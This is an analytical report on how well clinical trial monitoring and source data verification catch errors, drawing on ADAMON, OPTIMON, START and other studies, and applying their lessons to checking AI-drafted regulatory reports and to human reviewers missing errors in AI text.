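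So under the draft, a company may have to review all of a model's output if it hasn't tested the model enough. This fits the earlier argument about drafting tools whose error rate nobody has measured. PIC/S would also require a model to perform at least as well as the process it replaces, so the company would have to know how well its people were doing. According to Bhandari, proving that human reviewers are consistent is much less familiar work for most companies than validating a program.

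Annex 22 covers manufacturing, so it wouldn't apply to a clinical study report. It would matter more to a company like Purolea, whose AI-written specifications and production records would probably count as critical if it made drugs under EU rules.

The annex is not in force, and its restriction on language models may not be in the final version. In February 2026 the European Medicines Agency (EMA) reported about 1,300 public comments and expected to publish a final document by the end of the year. By June it expected to publish in early 2027, according to its meeting minutes, and the text was still a consultation draft on 4 November. Many respondents wanted regulators to judge each use by its risks rather than prohibit a technology, according to the trade publisher GMP Publishing. EMA held a workshop on the subject on 30 June and 1 July, and said it was still considering the implications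 of the responses.

### What the four views disagree about

Much of the disagreement between these three approaches and exhaustive review comes down to four questions of fact.

The case for exhaustive review depends on how many errors people catch when they read everything. If reviewers of a long document notice nearly all of them, exhaustive review does what its defenders want, and the main objection is cost. But a signature after a full check gives more assurance than is justified if reviewers notice only half the errors.

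Targeted checking depends on predicting where the consequential errors will be. A full check adds little if the plan puts 95% of them in the top grade, but if the plan captures only 60%, the other 40% are left to a sample that will probably miss them.

Screening looks much better if most consequential errors leave a trace that software can detect. A wrong number contradicts a table, and an invented article is missing from the databases. An unjustified interpretation, however, may contradict nothing. A death omitted from the draft leaves no sentence to flag, though a program that works from the tables could detect the omission.

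One wrong blood pressure reading barely changes the average in a trial with thousands of participants, but one wrong dose in a document can injure someone. When one error can do that much harm, even a reviewer who catches 95% of errors isn't good enough, and the company has a strong reason to take the dose directly from the data instead of letting a model write it.

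## Whether less monitoring left more serious errors in trials

Researchers who compare monitoring methods can count errors found, errors remaining or errors prevented, which are easy to confuse. Errors found are the ones monitors record, so a high number usually means that the checking works. Errors remaining are the ones somebody else discovers after the monitors have finished, so a high number means that the checking failed. Errors prevented are the ones staff never make because of the monitoring, and researchers have to infer them, for example from whether a site makes fewer mistakes as a trial goes on. If a reviewer corrects four of the five consequential errors in the 400-claim report, one remains, and the review has prevented errors only if the next draft has fewer of them.

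Four studies bear most directly on whether sponsors can safely cut back.

| Study | What the researchers compared | What they measured |
|---|---|---|
| ADAMON | Extensive or risk-adapted monitoring at 213 sites in 11 trials | Errors remaining, with some evidence on errors found and prevented |
| OPTIMON | Full or risk-adapted monitoring at 83 sites in 22 studies | Errors remaining |
| START monitoring substudy | Annual site visits or none at 196 sites in one trial | Errors found |
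| MONITORING | Full or targeted SDV of the same 126 patients' data in six trials | Errors remaining, judged against the fully verified data |

### What ADAMON compared

*Risk-adapted monitoring is not inferior to extensive on-site monitoring* (Brosteanu, Schwarz and colleagues, 2017) reports the larger of the two randomised comparisons of full and risk-based monitoring. The comparison covered 11 academic trials of treatments ranging from leukaemia drugs to surgery for broken wrists. The researchers randomised whole sites, 104 to extensive and 109 to risk-adapted monitoring, because a monitor who finds a problem often retrains the staff, which affects every patient at the site.

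At the extensively monitored sites, monitors confirmed that every patient existed, confirmed that every patient had consented, and checked all reported data against the source records. They visited as often as these checks required, and at least once a year.

At the other sites, the amount of checking depended on how risky the trial was. Three of the 11 trials were low risk, meaning the treatment was no more dangerous than standard care, the procedures were simple and there were no other warning signs. The other eight were intermediate risk.

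In an intermediate-risk trial, a monitor visited each site after its first one or two patients had joined and judged whether it had noticeable problems. Monitors generally returned to sites with problems at least three times a year and checked the key data of at least half the patients. They returned to the other sites at least once a year and checked the key data of at least a fifth of patients. They also verified all the data for one patient per site to catch systematic mistakes by staff. In a low-risk trial, a monitor visited each site once and checked the key data of at least a fifth of the patients recruited so far. Monitors checked consent for every patient in intermediate-risk trials, and for every patient who had joined before the visit in low-risk trials. A site got an extra visit if central monitoring found irregularities.

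One of the 11 trials compared two ways of closing a surgical opening in the small bowel. Its published design, *Hand-suture versus stapling for closure of loop ileostomy*, lists the key data as consent, the entry criteria, the treatment performed, the endpoints and serious adverse events. These are close to the critical claims in the running example.

Brosteanu and colleagues sent auditors from other institutions to find errors that remained after monitoring. The auditors usually worked in pairs and spent an average of 2.6 hours on each patient. They didn't know how monitors had checked the site and couldn't see the monitors' reports. They looked for major violations in five areas: consent, eligibility, treatment, endpoint measurement and the reporting of serious adverse events. They counted only uncorrected violations, which excluded any that a monitor had persuaded the site to fix.

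The auditors examined the files of 1,618 patients at 156 sites. They found at least one major problem in 64.2% of patients under extensive monitoring and 59.2% under risk-adapted monitoring. The difference almost disappeared when Brosteanu and colleagues compared sites within each trial, so it isn't evidence that less checking was better. The trials had very different error rates, and one with few problems contributed 212 patients to the risk-adapted group but only 107 to the extensive group. Extensive monitoring took 2.7 times as much time on site.

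### How to read the non-inferiority result

No study can prove that two methods produce exactly the same number of errors, but researchers can decide in advance how much worse the cheaper method may be. This limit is called the non-inferiority margin. They then calculate a confidence interval, which is the range of differences between the methods that are reasonably compatible with the data. If the whole interval is on the acceptable side of the margin, the cheaper method is non-inferior. If the interval crosses the margin, the study hasn't settled the question, and this doesn't by itself show that the cheaper method is worse.

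In ADAMON the margin was 0.60 on the logit scale. The logit of a rate *p* is the natural logarithm of its odds:

logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p))

Adding 0.60 to the logit multiplies the odds by about 1.8. If 7% of patients have a major finding under extensive monitoring, the odds are 7 to 93, or 0.075. Multiplying them by this factor gives 0.137, or a rate of 12%. Brosteanu and colleagues set the margin with this increase in mind. They used the logit scale because they expected error rates to differ between trials, and a fixed number of percentage points would have meant something different in each.

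The estimated effect of risk-adapted monitoring was −0.04, slightly in its favour, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.40 to 0.33. The upper limit is well below the margin of 0.60, so the result meets the test. However, the researchers had planned for 5% to 10% of patients to have a major finding, and the actual figure was about 62%. At that rate, the same margin allows a much larger percentage-point increase in patients with major findings.

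| Rate under extensive monitoring | Highest rate the margin allowed | Highest rate compatible with the results |
|---|---|---|
| 7% | 12% | 9% |
| 20% | 31% | 26% |
| 50% | 65% | 58% |

The margin allows a rise from 50% to 65%, which few people would describe as "not inferior". The conclusion doesn't depend on so generous a margin, because the results rule out an increase of more than 8.2 percentage points whatever the starting rate. A company running a similar test on its documents would do better to measure its error rate first, and then set the margin in units it cares about, such as consequential errors per report.

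### Equal results, but at a high error rate

ADAMON is good evidence that extensive monitoring did little better than the lighter kind. But most patients in both groups had a major problem that nobody had fixed, so the trial doesn't show that either kind worked well. If 60% of a company's reports went out with a consequential error under either of two review methods, the company could sensibly choose the cheaper one, but it would still have a serious problem.

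The rate was high partly because the auditors applied strict definitions. Of the 292 consent findings, 180 were about the date beside the patient's signature, which was missing, late or in someone else's handwriting. The auditors found no sign that anyone had joined a trial without knowing it. More worrying were the 227 cases in which staff had ignored a rule for changing a patient's treatment, and the 90 relevant deviations in dose. Brosteanu and colleagues did not investigate whether any of these findings affected the trials' conclusions, so a major finding in ADAMON is not necessarily a consequential error in the sense used here.

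They attributed much of the problem to needlessly complicated or ambiguous trial protocols, and concluded that simple source data verification could neither prevent nor repair most of the violations. A monitor who reads a chart in June can't undo a wrong dose that a nurse gave in March. When neither monitoring method can do much about most errors, both will leave similar numbers of them, even if one is better at catching the errors that can be fixed. Additional checking has more scope to help with documents, because a reviewer who notices a false sentence in a draft can correct it.

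The main measure could also have hidden a difference between the methods, because it counted a patient with five major problems the same as a patient with one. In one trial, 67 of the 68 audited patients had at least one major problem, so the measure could show almost no difference there. The results by type of error partly reduce this concern. In each of the five areas, the estimated difference was close to zero and the confidence interval excluded the margin.

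But even this breakdown hid a difference in how serious adverse events were reported. The share of patients with a reporting problem was almost identical, at 18.4% under extensive monitoring and 18.1% under risk-adapted monitoring, because the auditors counted late reports and missing reports in the same way. Of the events reported late or never, sites had never reported 23 of 128 (18%) under extensive monitoring, compared with 50 of 162 (31%) under risk-adapted monitoring. The extra checking seems to have uncovered some missing events, so the sponsor learned of them late instead of never, which is a real improvement for anyone judging whether a drug is safe.

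The numbers are small and come from an exploratory analysis, but the explanation is plausible. Under the lighter plan, monitors didn't have to look for unreported events in patients outside their sample. The equivalent error in a document would be leaving out a death, and ADAMON suggests that checking only a sample is a poor way to catch such omissions.

Sampling did much better at showing how common problems were. Among patients whose records monitors had checked in all five areas, they reported findings for 62.0% under extensive monitoring and 64.1% under risk-adapted monitoring, so the lighter plan gave the sponsor about the same information about the error rate. Monitors reported findings for 465 patients under the extensive plan and only 287 under the risk-adapted plan, although the risk-adapted group was larger. A manager who compared only these totals would underestimate how much the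 lighter plan revealed about the error rate. But the lighter plan couldn't correct individual errors in records that nobody had opened, so a sponsor has to act on what the sample shows.

### The trials that nobody tested

ADAMON excluded high-risk trials. Under its framework, monitors of such a trial would generally visit sites more than six times a year and check consent and all the key data for every patient. This is so close to extensive monitoring that there was little difference to test. OPTIMON, which had four levels of risk, also included no studies from the highest level.

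*Generating evidence on a risk-based monitoring approach in the academic setting* looked back at 43 studies monitored under ADAMON's framework and found fewer problems in the high-risk ones. It suggests this is because stricter regulation leads to better planning. But the high-risk studies were visited more often than the others, so the finding doesn't show that they would be safe with less checking.

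So the randomised evidence doesn't cover reducing checks where the stakes are highest. One such case would be a short dosing guide in which an error in almost any claim could injure someone, but it would get nearly exhaustive review under the framework anyway.

### OPTIMON and the pooled estimate

The French study OPTIMON is less reassuring. Its researchers presented results at conferences in 2015 and 2017 but had not published a full report when reviewers assessed the study for Cochrane, which produces systematic reviews of medical evidence. The most detailed account is in Klatte's 2022 doctoral thesis, *Development and assessment of evidence-based strategies towards increased feasibility and transparency*, which contains the full Cochrane review.

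OPTIMON's lighter plans cut monitoring more than ADAMON's did. In the lowest-risk studies, monitors made no routine site visits. At the next risk level, they made one visit and checked the key data of 10% of the participants. The researchers planned to enrol 1,800 patients, according to *optimisation of monitoring for clinical research studies*, Veeva's copy of the registry entry, but they analysed 759.

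After monitoring, 40% of patients under the risk-adapted plan still had a major error, compared with 34% under full monitoring. The relative difference estimated by the statistical model was 8% in favour of full monitoring, with an upper confidence limit of 22%. That limit exceeded the 11% non-inferiority margin, so OPTIMON failed to show that the risk-adapted plan was non-inferior. The estimate was also too imprecise to show that the plan was worse.

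Major eligibility errors affected 12% of patients under the lighter plan and 6% under full monitoring. Klatte suggests that confirming eligibility usually requires a lot of reading in the patient's records, which a lighter plan cuts. ADAMON found no such gap, so the difference may be due to chance. If it is real, the claims in a document that correspond to eligibility would be those that draw on many sources, such as the number of participants who met every entry criterion.

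*New monitoring strategies for clinical trials*, the summary of the Cochrane review, combines ADAMON and OPTIMON into a single estimate. The risk of a patient having a major or critical finding was 1.03 times as high under risk-based monitoring as under full monitoring, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.81 to 1.33. If 34% of patients have such a finding under full monitoring, that interval corresponds to about 28% to 45% under risk-based monitoring, and 45% would be substantially worse.

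Cochrane is nevertheless "moderately certain" that risk-based monitoring is not inferior. Moderate is the second-highest of four grades, and means that further research is likely to affect confidence in the estimate and may change the estimate itself. Klatte is more careful in the full review's discussion, writing that formally demonstrating non-inferiority would need more studies. This seems the better reading because, although the pooled figure gives no sign that risk-based monitoring is worse, the evidence that it is about as good comes mostly from ADAMON.

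The review includes eight studies found in searches up to March 2021. Some of them did not compare full with reduced monitoring. The British study TEMPER, for example, tested ways of choosing which sites to visit. There appears to have been no randomised comparison of full and reduced monitoring since then. Other research on the subject continues. *Determining the extent and frequency of on-site monitoring*, for example, presents a statistical method for deciding how much on-site monitoring a trial needs.

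### What site visits found in START

START was an international trial of when people with HIV should begin treatment. Wyman Engen, Huppler Hullsiek and colleagues used it to test whether monitors needed to visit the sites at all (*A randomized evaluation of on-site monitoring nested in a multinational randomized trial*, 2020). They randomly assigned 99 sites to annual visits and 97 to none.

The sites without visits still had two of the three layers of checking that visited sites had. Statisticians reviewed the incoming data continuously, and the sites' own staff carried out local monitoring twice a year. *Monitoring substudy*, from CHIP, whose monitors made some of the visits, describes this local monitoring as searching medical and regulatory records for anything the site hadn't reported.

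Monitoring visits led to more serious violations being found. At sites that had visits, 134 of 2,107 participants (6.4%) had a serious violation on record, compared with 85 of 2,264 (3.8%) at sites without visits. The odds ratio was 1.7, with a confidence interval from 1.1 to 2.7.

Sites without visits had fewer recorded violations, most likely because similar errors there went undetected. Randomisation should have made the two groups of sites about equally prone to error, and no independent auditor checked afterwards for errors that everyone had missed, so the counts include only errors that were found. For example, Wyman Engen and colleagues counted participants with a serious event reported more than six months late, and found 34 at visited sites and 19 at unvisited ones. These figures leave out any event that nobody discovered, because it was never reported.

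The largest relative difference was in eligibility violations, with 12 at the visited sites and one at the others. In START, these included enrolling someone who was pregnant, had already taken HIV drugs or didn't have HIV. Consent violations were the most common kind in both groups, but usually the latest consent form was just missing its signature page. The coordinating centres followed these up and found no participant who lacked proper consent. The monitors found no fraud.

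The visits cost just over $2 million in staff time and travel. The visited sites recorded violations in 134 participants, compared with about 79 if their rate had matched that of the other sites. The cost was therefore roughly $37,000 for each additional participant with a recorded violation. Wyman Engen and colleagues concluded that the visits were of limited value to START, given the cost and the kind of problems they uncovered.

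That conclusion is reasonable for a trial with thousands of participants. But someone deciding whether to skip the last layer of review for a document should consider both how many extra errors would remain and what they would be.

### Checking only the key data

Of the four studies, MONITORING is closest to the choice between checking 400 claims and checking 40. Researchers at the university hospital in Rennes, France, took the case report forms of 126 patients in six trials and processed them twice. One version went through full SDV. In the other, the monitor verified only the key data (consent, the entry criteria, the main prognostic factors, the primary endpoint and serious adverse events). Both versions then went through the same computer checks and queries.

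The researchers treated the fully verified database as correct and counted how often the other database differed from it. The two differed in 1.47% of all 137,008 values (about 2,000) and in 0.78% of the 18,124 key values (about 140).

Those 140 are surprising because the targeted plan, like the full plan, verified key data for every patient, so skipped checks can't explain them. Some may be errors that a monitor noticed in one pass and missed in the other, or they may have come from the queries that followed. Either way, choosing the right data to check did not guarantee the same result.

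The true rate of remaining errors could be higher than 1.47%, because an error that both processes missed would not show up as a difference. Klatte also points out that monitors checking the key data may have corrected wrong values they happened to notice elsewhere, which would make targeted SDV look better than it was. Cochrane's reviewers rated the certainty of this evidence as low. Still, the 0.78% difference is small, and it came from routine handling of real trial data.

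Targeted SDV took the monitor 140 hours, down from 317, but it cost more overall because data managers had to raise 587 more queries. At an estimated half an hour each, these extra queries took about 294 hours, more than the 177 the monitor had saved. The researchers put the saving on monitoring at €5,841 and the extra cost of queries at €8,922, a net increase of €3,081. Klatte notes that this may partly reflect inexperience with a new procedure.

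ADAMON's figure of 2.7 covers only time on site, and OPTIMON's estimate that full monitoring cost 3.4 times as much covers only travel and monitors. Neither includes extra work at the coordinating centre. An organisation that cuts its review of AI drafts should subtract the hours colleagues later spend on errors the reviewers would have caught, or it may overestimate the saving.

### Whether monitoring prevented errors

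In ADAMON, Brosteanu and colleagues found no consistent trend toward fewer problems among patients who joined a site later, under either monitoring plan. Such a trend would be expected if feedback from monitors taught staff to do better, which sponsors often give as a reason for site visits. Every site had some monitoring, though, so the study can't show whether staff would have been more careless if they had expected no visits at all.

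Monitors recorded consent problems in 432 patients, and by the time of the audit 298 of these (69%) no longer had one. The repair rate was 65.5% under extensive monitoring and 73.8% under the risk-adapted plan, so more visits didn't lead to a higher repair rate. Among patients whom the monitors had passed, the auditors found consent problems in 7.0% under extensive monitoring and 8.7% under the risk-adapted plan. According to the monitors' reports, the response to their findings in some trials was too weak to deal with systematic problems.

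The clearest example of prevention comes from OPTIMON, where staff checked consent forms without visiting the sites. Under the lighter plan, sites had to fax a copy of each form to the coordinating centre before the patient joined the study, with the name and signature masked. Staff could spot a missing date or an unfilled box in time to correct it, and this remote check identified 80% of the faults in the forms. Consent was the only area where the lighter plan clearly had better results, with major errors in 7% of patients compared with 10% under full monitoring.

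## How many errors full verification finds and misses in trials

Lighter monitoring may have matched full monitoring either because there were few errors for the extra checks to find or because monitors missed many of the errors in the records they checked. Hamidi and colleagues lean towards the second explanation. They suggest that Cochrane's reviewers saw little difference between monitoring strategies because SDV probably has a high error rate, so sponsors lose little by doing less of it. That would fit ADAMON, where auditors found a major problem in about 60% of patients under either plan, though SDV could not have repaired most of those problems.

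### What monitors corrected

Sheetz and colleagues estimated the median yield of 1.1% from the timing of corrections. Monitors often leave handwritten notes for a site instead of raising a formal query, so the trial software may not record why somebody changed a field. Sheetz and colleagues therefore attributed corrections to SDV if they were made soon after a monitor's check or while a monitor's query was open.

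This method can overcount or undercount the errors that SDV catches. If a nurse happens to fix her own typing mistake the day after a monitor's visit, the fix counts as a success for SDV, but a fix prompted by a monitor's note isn't counted if the site takes too long to make it. Sheetz and colleagues also couldn't separate SDV from source data review.

SDV led to about as many corrections as each of the two other sources. Automatic queries led to corrections to 1.4% of the data, and reviews by data managers, statisticians and others led to corrections to 1.2%. SDV corrected the largest share of data in cancer trials (2.7%) and the smallest in studies of how the body processes a drug (0.5%).

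A bigger limitation is that Sheetz and colleagues couldn't separate critical data from the rest. Suppose a database has 10,000 fields, 1,000 of them critical, and monitors correct 110, for an overall yield of 1.1%. If the corrections are spread evenly, 11 are in critical fields, which is 1.1% of those fields. If half the corrections are in critical fields, the figure is 5.5%, which few sponsors would call negligible. Sheetz and colleagues concluded that SDV of non-critical data is unnecessary, and they may be right, but they couldn't show it without separating the two kinds of data.

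They also suggested that later reviews would have caught some of the errors without SDV. *Effectiveness of remote risk-based monitoring and potential benefits* reports that, in one set of trial data, only SDV could have detected 21 of the errors in critical data, about 40% of the total. Those 21 errors affected 2.1% of the critical data, nearly twice the yield that Sheetz and colleagues found across all data.

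The 1.1% also seems to greatly understate how well monitors find missing adverse events. In the median study, sites entered 7.5% of all adverse events within a day of a monitor's check and 11.8% within a week. For serious adverse events, the figures were 1.7% and 3.6%. Sites would have entered some of these anyway, for example when they were waiting for a laboratory result. But unreported events are hard to detect with automatic checks, as *Measuring Data Quality* (2024) points out in its guidance from SCDM, a society of clinical data managers. Even Sheetz and colleagues accept that on-site checks may be useful for finding such events.

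Their review of audits is weaker evidence against SDV than it looks. Only 11% of the major or critical findings concerned SDV, but auditors see only the problems that remain after monitoring, and heavy SDV was still normal in the period covered, January 2012 to May 2014. SDV may have already removed most transcription errors, which would explain their low share of the findings.

Sheetz and colleagues also wrote that less than 1% of the SDV-related findings were critical. By their own counts, nine of the 157 were critical, or nearly 6%. They got the lower figure by dividing those nine by all 1,376 findings. They declared no conflicts of interest, although some of them worked for drug companies, which would save money by cutting SDV.

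A recent trial had an even lower yield. *Systematic data capture reduces the need for source data verification* (Abbasi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes I-SPY COVID, which tested drugs in 1,111 patients with severe COVID-19 at American hospitals. The trial did no SDV during enrollment. Instead, staff filled in a short daily checklist for each patient, and at 15 sites software eventually copied laboratory results and medications directly from the medical record.

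After the trial had closed all its drug arms, one of the funders insisted on extensive source data verification (SDV). It covered 333 patients and led to changes in 1,234 of 340,532 fields, or 0.36%. No patient's outcome changed from death to recovery or from recovery to death, but the recorded day of recovery changed in nine cases, and the checkers added two adverse events. The work took 61,073 hours and cost $6.1 million, or about 49 hours and $4,900 per changed field.

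Abbasi and colleagues, some of whom ran the trial, think their approach could eliminate the need for manual SDV. The checklist and automatic copying are good reasons to expect clean data. But the checkers would also have found few errors if they had missed many.

### What was still wrong after full verification

Checking the same data again after a trial ends reveals some of what the monitors missed. *Impact of source data verification on data quality in clinical trials* (Andersen, Byrjalsen and colleagues, 2015) reports such a check for three trials in osteoarthritis and osteoporosis, with 2,566 patients and more than 3 million fields. *Appendix 3 Research Design and Context Detail for Included Quantitative Articles*, a supplement to the review by Hamidi and colleagues, describes the method. During the trials, monitors verified all data for a quarter of the patients and for the first ten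 at each site. For the others, they verified consent, the entry criteria, the first adverse event, all serious adverse events and the records of drug supplies. Once the databases were final, two trained people compared all the data with the source documents.

Andersen and colleagues found errors in 0.53% of fields for the partly verified patients and 0.27% for the fully verified ones. No site had error-free data. They calculated that monitors had to verify about 370 data points to avoid one error, and concluded that the benefit was too small to support full source data verification.

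The same figures allow a rough estimate of sensitivity. If both groups of patients started with the same error rate, and partial SDV removed hardly any errors, then full SDV removed about half:

(0.53 − 0.27) / 0.53 = 49%

Partial SDV must have removed some errors, so the true figure is probably a little higher. If monitors had verified a fifth of the fields for the partly verified patients, the estimate would be 55%. It would be higher still if staff made more mistakes with their first ten patients, who were all in the fully verified group. But the people who rechecked the data may have missed the same hard-to-spot errors as the monitors, which would make the estimate too high. Patients were not randomly assigned to the two groups, so the estimate can't be more precise than "about half". That is still far below the near-perfect detection that a signature after a full check is supposed to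 guarantee.

*Impact of monitoring approaches on data quality in clinical trials* (2023), also led by Andersen, compares one trial under risk-based monitoring with three under "classic" monitoring. All four took place at the same three Danish sites, and people again verified the data after the trials ended.

| Share of fields still wrong | Risk-based | Classic |
|---|---|---|
| All data | 0.40% | 0.37% |
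| Major efficacy data | 0.15% | 0.28% |
| Major safety data | 0.49% | 0.67% |

Classic monitoring was the same mixture as in the earlier study, with full SDV for only a minority of patients, so the study does not compare reduced SDV with full SDV. The overall difference of 0.03 percentage points is statistically significant mainly because the researchers checked about two million fields, and the difference in major safety data could easily be due to chance. The efficacy result looks better for risk-based monitoring, but the trials had different patients and forms, so the monitoring may not be the reason. Andersen and colleagues advised caution because error rates varied under classic monitoring.

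The risk-based plan required monitors to verify all high-risk data. If that included the major safety data, as seems likely, about one in 200 of those fields was still wrong after monitors had checked every one. The MONITORING study had a similar result for its key data.

Both studies have a commercial connection. Nordic Bioscience, a European biotech company, lists *Impact of source data verification on data quality in clinical trials* on its website. Medidata's customer story *Nordic Bioscience Targets 20 Percent SDV with Risk-Based Monitoring* (2022) describes the company as already a pioneer of reduced SDV. These connections are a reason to consider the error rates separately from the studies' conclusions, though they don't make the rates wrong.

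### A cancer trial with two databases

*The Value of Source Data Verification in a Cancer Clinical Trial* (Tudur Smith, Stocken and colleagues, 2012) compares two databases for the same 533 patients with advanced cancer, who joined a trial at 75 British hospitals between 2002 and 2005. The first database came from the hospitals' forms, with some central checks but no SDV. Near the end of the trial, its managers decided to send experienced monitors to verify all the important data for every patient. The monitors' results went into a separate database, so comparing the two could reveal omissions in either.

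SDV found 29 deaths, 125 CT scans and 36 serious adverse events that were missing from the original data. But it missed other items that the original data contained, including 35 scans and 29 serious adverse events. It also failed to identify four ineligible patients. Three had had a CT scan outside the permitted 30-day window before joining the trial, and the fourth had the wrong type of cancer. Tudur Smith and colleagues speculated that the monitors lacked clinical knowledge. They also thought that the trial team might eventually have resolved the discrepancy, because SDV normally involves some discussion with the site.

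How much SDV caught depended on the kind of item. It found 460 (93%) of the 495 scans in the original data but none of the four patients already known to be ineligible. It was very accurate about whether patients had died, since the national death register revealed only one death that both databases lacked, but less accurate about when. The register and the verified data disagreed about the date for 53 patients (about 10%), although the register couldn't confirm that five of them had died. A single sensitivity figure for SDV would hide these differences, as it probably would for a reviewer who is good at spotting wrong numbers but knows little about statistics.

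The estimated effect of treatment on survival was the same to two decimal places in the original data, the verified data and the register. The estimated odds of tumour response were 2.45 times as high with the experimental treatment as with the control in the original data, but only 1.67 times as high in the verified data. Both results favour the treatment, but a doctor might weigh them quite differently. Most of the change arose because the two databases contained different scans.

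Even when both databases included a scan, they classified the tumour's response differently in 62 of 460 cases (13%). Tudur Smith and colleagues were not sure that the verified version was correct, because reading a scan takes judgement and the monitors may have known less than the doctors. Hamidi and colleagues distinguish a discrepancy, where two values differ, from an error, where a value differs from the truth. With scans, SDV could find many discrepancies without establishing which were errors.

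Tudur Smith and colleagues estimated that using the death register cost about £2,000, compared with £21,000 for verifying survival by SDV.

### Why a low yield can mean a weak check

None of these results shows what share of all actual errors SDV finds. Every assessment that Hamidi and colleagues reviewed was relative, such as a count of what one method missed and another found, or the share of findings that led to a change in the database. One study reported both what SDV detected and what it missed, but only for informed consent. Hamidi and colleagues find it ironic that trials must keep calibration records for their devices but not for the people who check the data.

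They warn that cutting SDV without knowing how many critical findings would go undetected is contrary to good clinical practice. That seems too strong for trials like those in ADAMON, where auditors measured the remaining problems directly and didn't need to know how sensitive the monitors were. The warning is fair when the case for cutting SDV depends on low yields. A sponsor that keeps full SDV without knowing its sensitivity also can't tell how much benefit it gets for the money.

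Suppose monitors correct 110 fields in each of two databases of 10,000 fields.

| | Clean data, good check | Poor data, weak check |
|---|---|---|
| Errors before checking | 125 | 550 |
| Share of errors noticed | 88% | 20% |
| Fields corrected | 110 | 110 |
| Errors remaining | 15 | 440 |

The second database still has almost 30 times as many errors as the first. In the first trial, cutting SDV would be reasonable, as long as the data stay clean. In the second, SDV achieves little, but the sponsor should look for a better check.

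The number of errors SDV finds also depends on how the data were recorded and checked beforehand. Hamidi and colleagues describe an observational study with few earlier quality checks, where the errors SDV found would have affected the results. In two of the studies where SDV made no difference, the data had already gone through queries or staff had recorded them on structured worksheets. Finding few errors in a carefully run trial is therefore weak evidence of how SDV would perform on messier data.

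### Planted errors

The most direct way to measure sensitivity is to plant errors and count how many the reviewers catch. Suppose somebody adds 50 errors to a copy of each database in the example. The monitors of the first would catch about 44 and those of the second about 10. Dividing the number of real corrections by the share caught then gives the original number of errors:

110 / 0.88 = 125 and 110 / 0.20 = 550

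*Evaluating the evaluators* (2022) similarly recommends that the whole industry share reference datasets with known errors. Researchers would test each monitoring method on these datasets and publish its sensitivity, its specificity (the share of correct items it does not flag), and how long it takes to reach a critical finding.

If the planted errors are easier to spot than real ones, the test will overstate how many errors reviewers catch. A plausible number from the wrong row of the right table is a fair test, but a dose of 5,000 mg instead of 50 mg is too obvious to test much. Some of the planted errors should be omissions, such as a death deleted from the draft. Each kind of error is best counted separately, since the cancer trial showed how much sensitivity can vary.

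Planting more errors also gives a more precise estimate of a reviewer's sensitivity. A reviewer who catches 9 out of 10 planted errors could have a true sensitivity from about 55% to nearly 100%. With 44 out of 50, the range is about 76% to 95%. Fifty errors would make a 400-claim report look suspiciously bad, so an organisation would do better to plant a few in each of many reports. Reviewers shouldn't know which reports contain planted errors, and someone must keep a list of the errors and remove them all before each report goes out.

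### Independent double checking

Two people can also check the same material separately and compare what they found. The less their lists overlap, the more errors both have probably missed. This method avoids having to invent realistic errors.

The scans in the cancer trial show how the calculation works, with the two databases as the two checkers. SDV found 585 scans, and the original data contained 460 of them, or 79%. If the original data also contained 79% of the scans that SDV missed, the 35 that turned up there imply about 44 in total. So both databases lacked about nine or ten scans. The general formula is:

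missed by both = (found only by A × found only by B) / found by both

which here is 35 × 125 / 460, or 9.5.

The formula assumes that missing an item in one check doesn't make it more likely to be missed in the other. But some errors are hard for anyone to spot, so both people miss them and the formula's estimate is too low. In this trial, another problem pushed the estimate up, because many of the extra scans that SDV found were probably not part of the trial's schedule, so the hospitals had no reason to report them.

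The second check should be blind to the first. In ordinary SDV, the monitor can see the value on the form, and if the form says 124, it is easier to misread a 142 in the chart as 124. Lane, Davis and colleagues avoided this in a British trial of prostate cancer treatments (*Evaluation of source data verification in a multicentre cancer trial (PROTECT)*, 2013). Two experienced data managers filled in new forms from the records of 161 participants without seeing the original ones. This took an average of 51 minutes per participant, for about four forms each. The SDV in I-SPY COVID took about 183 hours per patient, though for some 30 forms each, so blind checking of a sample need not take long by comparison.

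For an AI draft, an organisation could blank out the numbers in the 40 critical claims and ask a second reviewer to fill them in from the statistical tables. If the reviewer's numbers differed from the draft's, a third person would have to check the source, since the reviewer can be wrong too.

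## How well people find errors in fluent AI drafts

Hamidi and colleagues found no study that had measured SDV's sensitivity against the truth. Researchers have started to run that kind of test on people who use AI text, by giving professionals text with known errors and counting how many they miss. Most of these studies are medical and use short texts, such as a reply to a patient, so they are only a rough guide to how well someone would find errors in a 400-claim report.

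### Doctors editing AI-drafted replies

Biro and colleagues ran the experiment closest to reviewing a draft. In their 2025 simulation, primary care doctors edited replies that AI had drafted to patients' messages, and some of the drafts contained factual errors or harmful omissions. On average the doctors missed two thirds of the faulty drafts, according to a digest for clinicians, PcMed Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses to Patient Portal Messages?*

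That is a sensitivity of about one third. At that rate, a reviewer of the 400-claim report would catch one or two of its five consequential errors and sign the report with the others uncorrected.

The figure counts an error as missed if the doctor didn't revise the draft to deal with it. Some doctors may have noticed a problem and thought it too small to fix, or read less carefully because no real patient was waiting. Tracing a number to a table is also more mechanical than judging whether a reply is safe, so reviewers of a study report may well do better. But Medical Economics' *pros and cons of ai patient portal messages* reports that doctors welcome these tools because they save time, and someone who uses a draft to save time has a reason not to spend it on checking. Reviewers have the same reason when their company adopts AI drafting to finish its reports sooner.

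### Doctors given wrong advice

A randomised trial registered as *Trust or Verify?* and planned for mid-2025 tested whether wrong AI advice would mislead doctors trained to be careful with it. All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy. They worked through six fictitious cases and could consult OpenAI's language model GPT-4o. The researchers gave one group suggestions without errors and deliberately inserted clinically significant errors into the other group's suggestions. About 70% of participants consulted the model, and those who got the faulty suggestions scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning, according to the summary in NEJM Clinician.

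The newsletter AI-Rx gives figures that appear to come from this trial. The group with sound advice scored 84.9%, and the group with faulty advice scored about 14 percentage points lower. If the doctors who never consulted the model were unaffected, the drop among those who did was about 20 points.

Both groups had the AI, so the errors caused the drop in scores, not "AI exposure" as the newsletter says. The newsletter also concludes that training doesn't solve the problem. The trial did show that the course wasn't enough, but it can't show how much the course helped because there was no untrained group.

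Other experiments had similar results. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, describes a simulation in which wrong AI recommendations lowered the accuracy of 223 health professionals below their baseline. Correct recommendations helped them a great deal, which is why people come to rely on them. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, a model's suggestions improved the diagnoses of less experienced physicians but not those of specialists. Biased suggestions removed much of the improvement.

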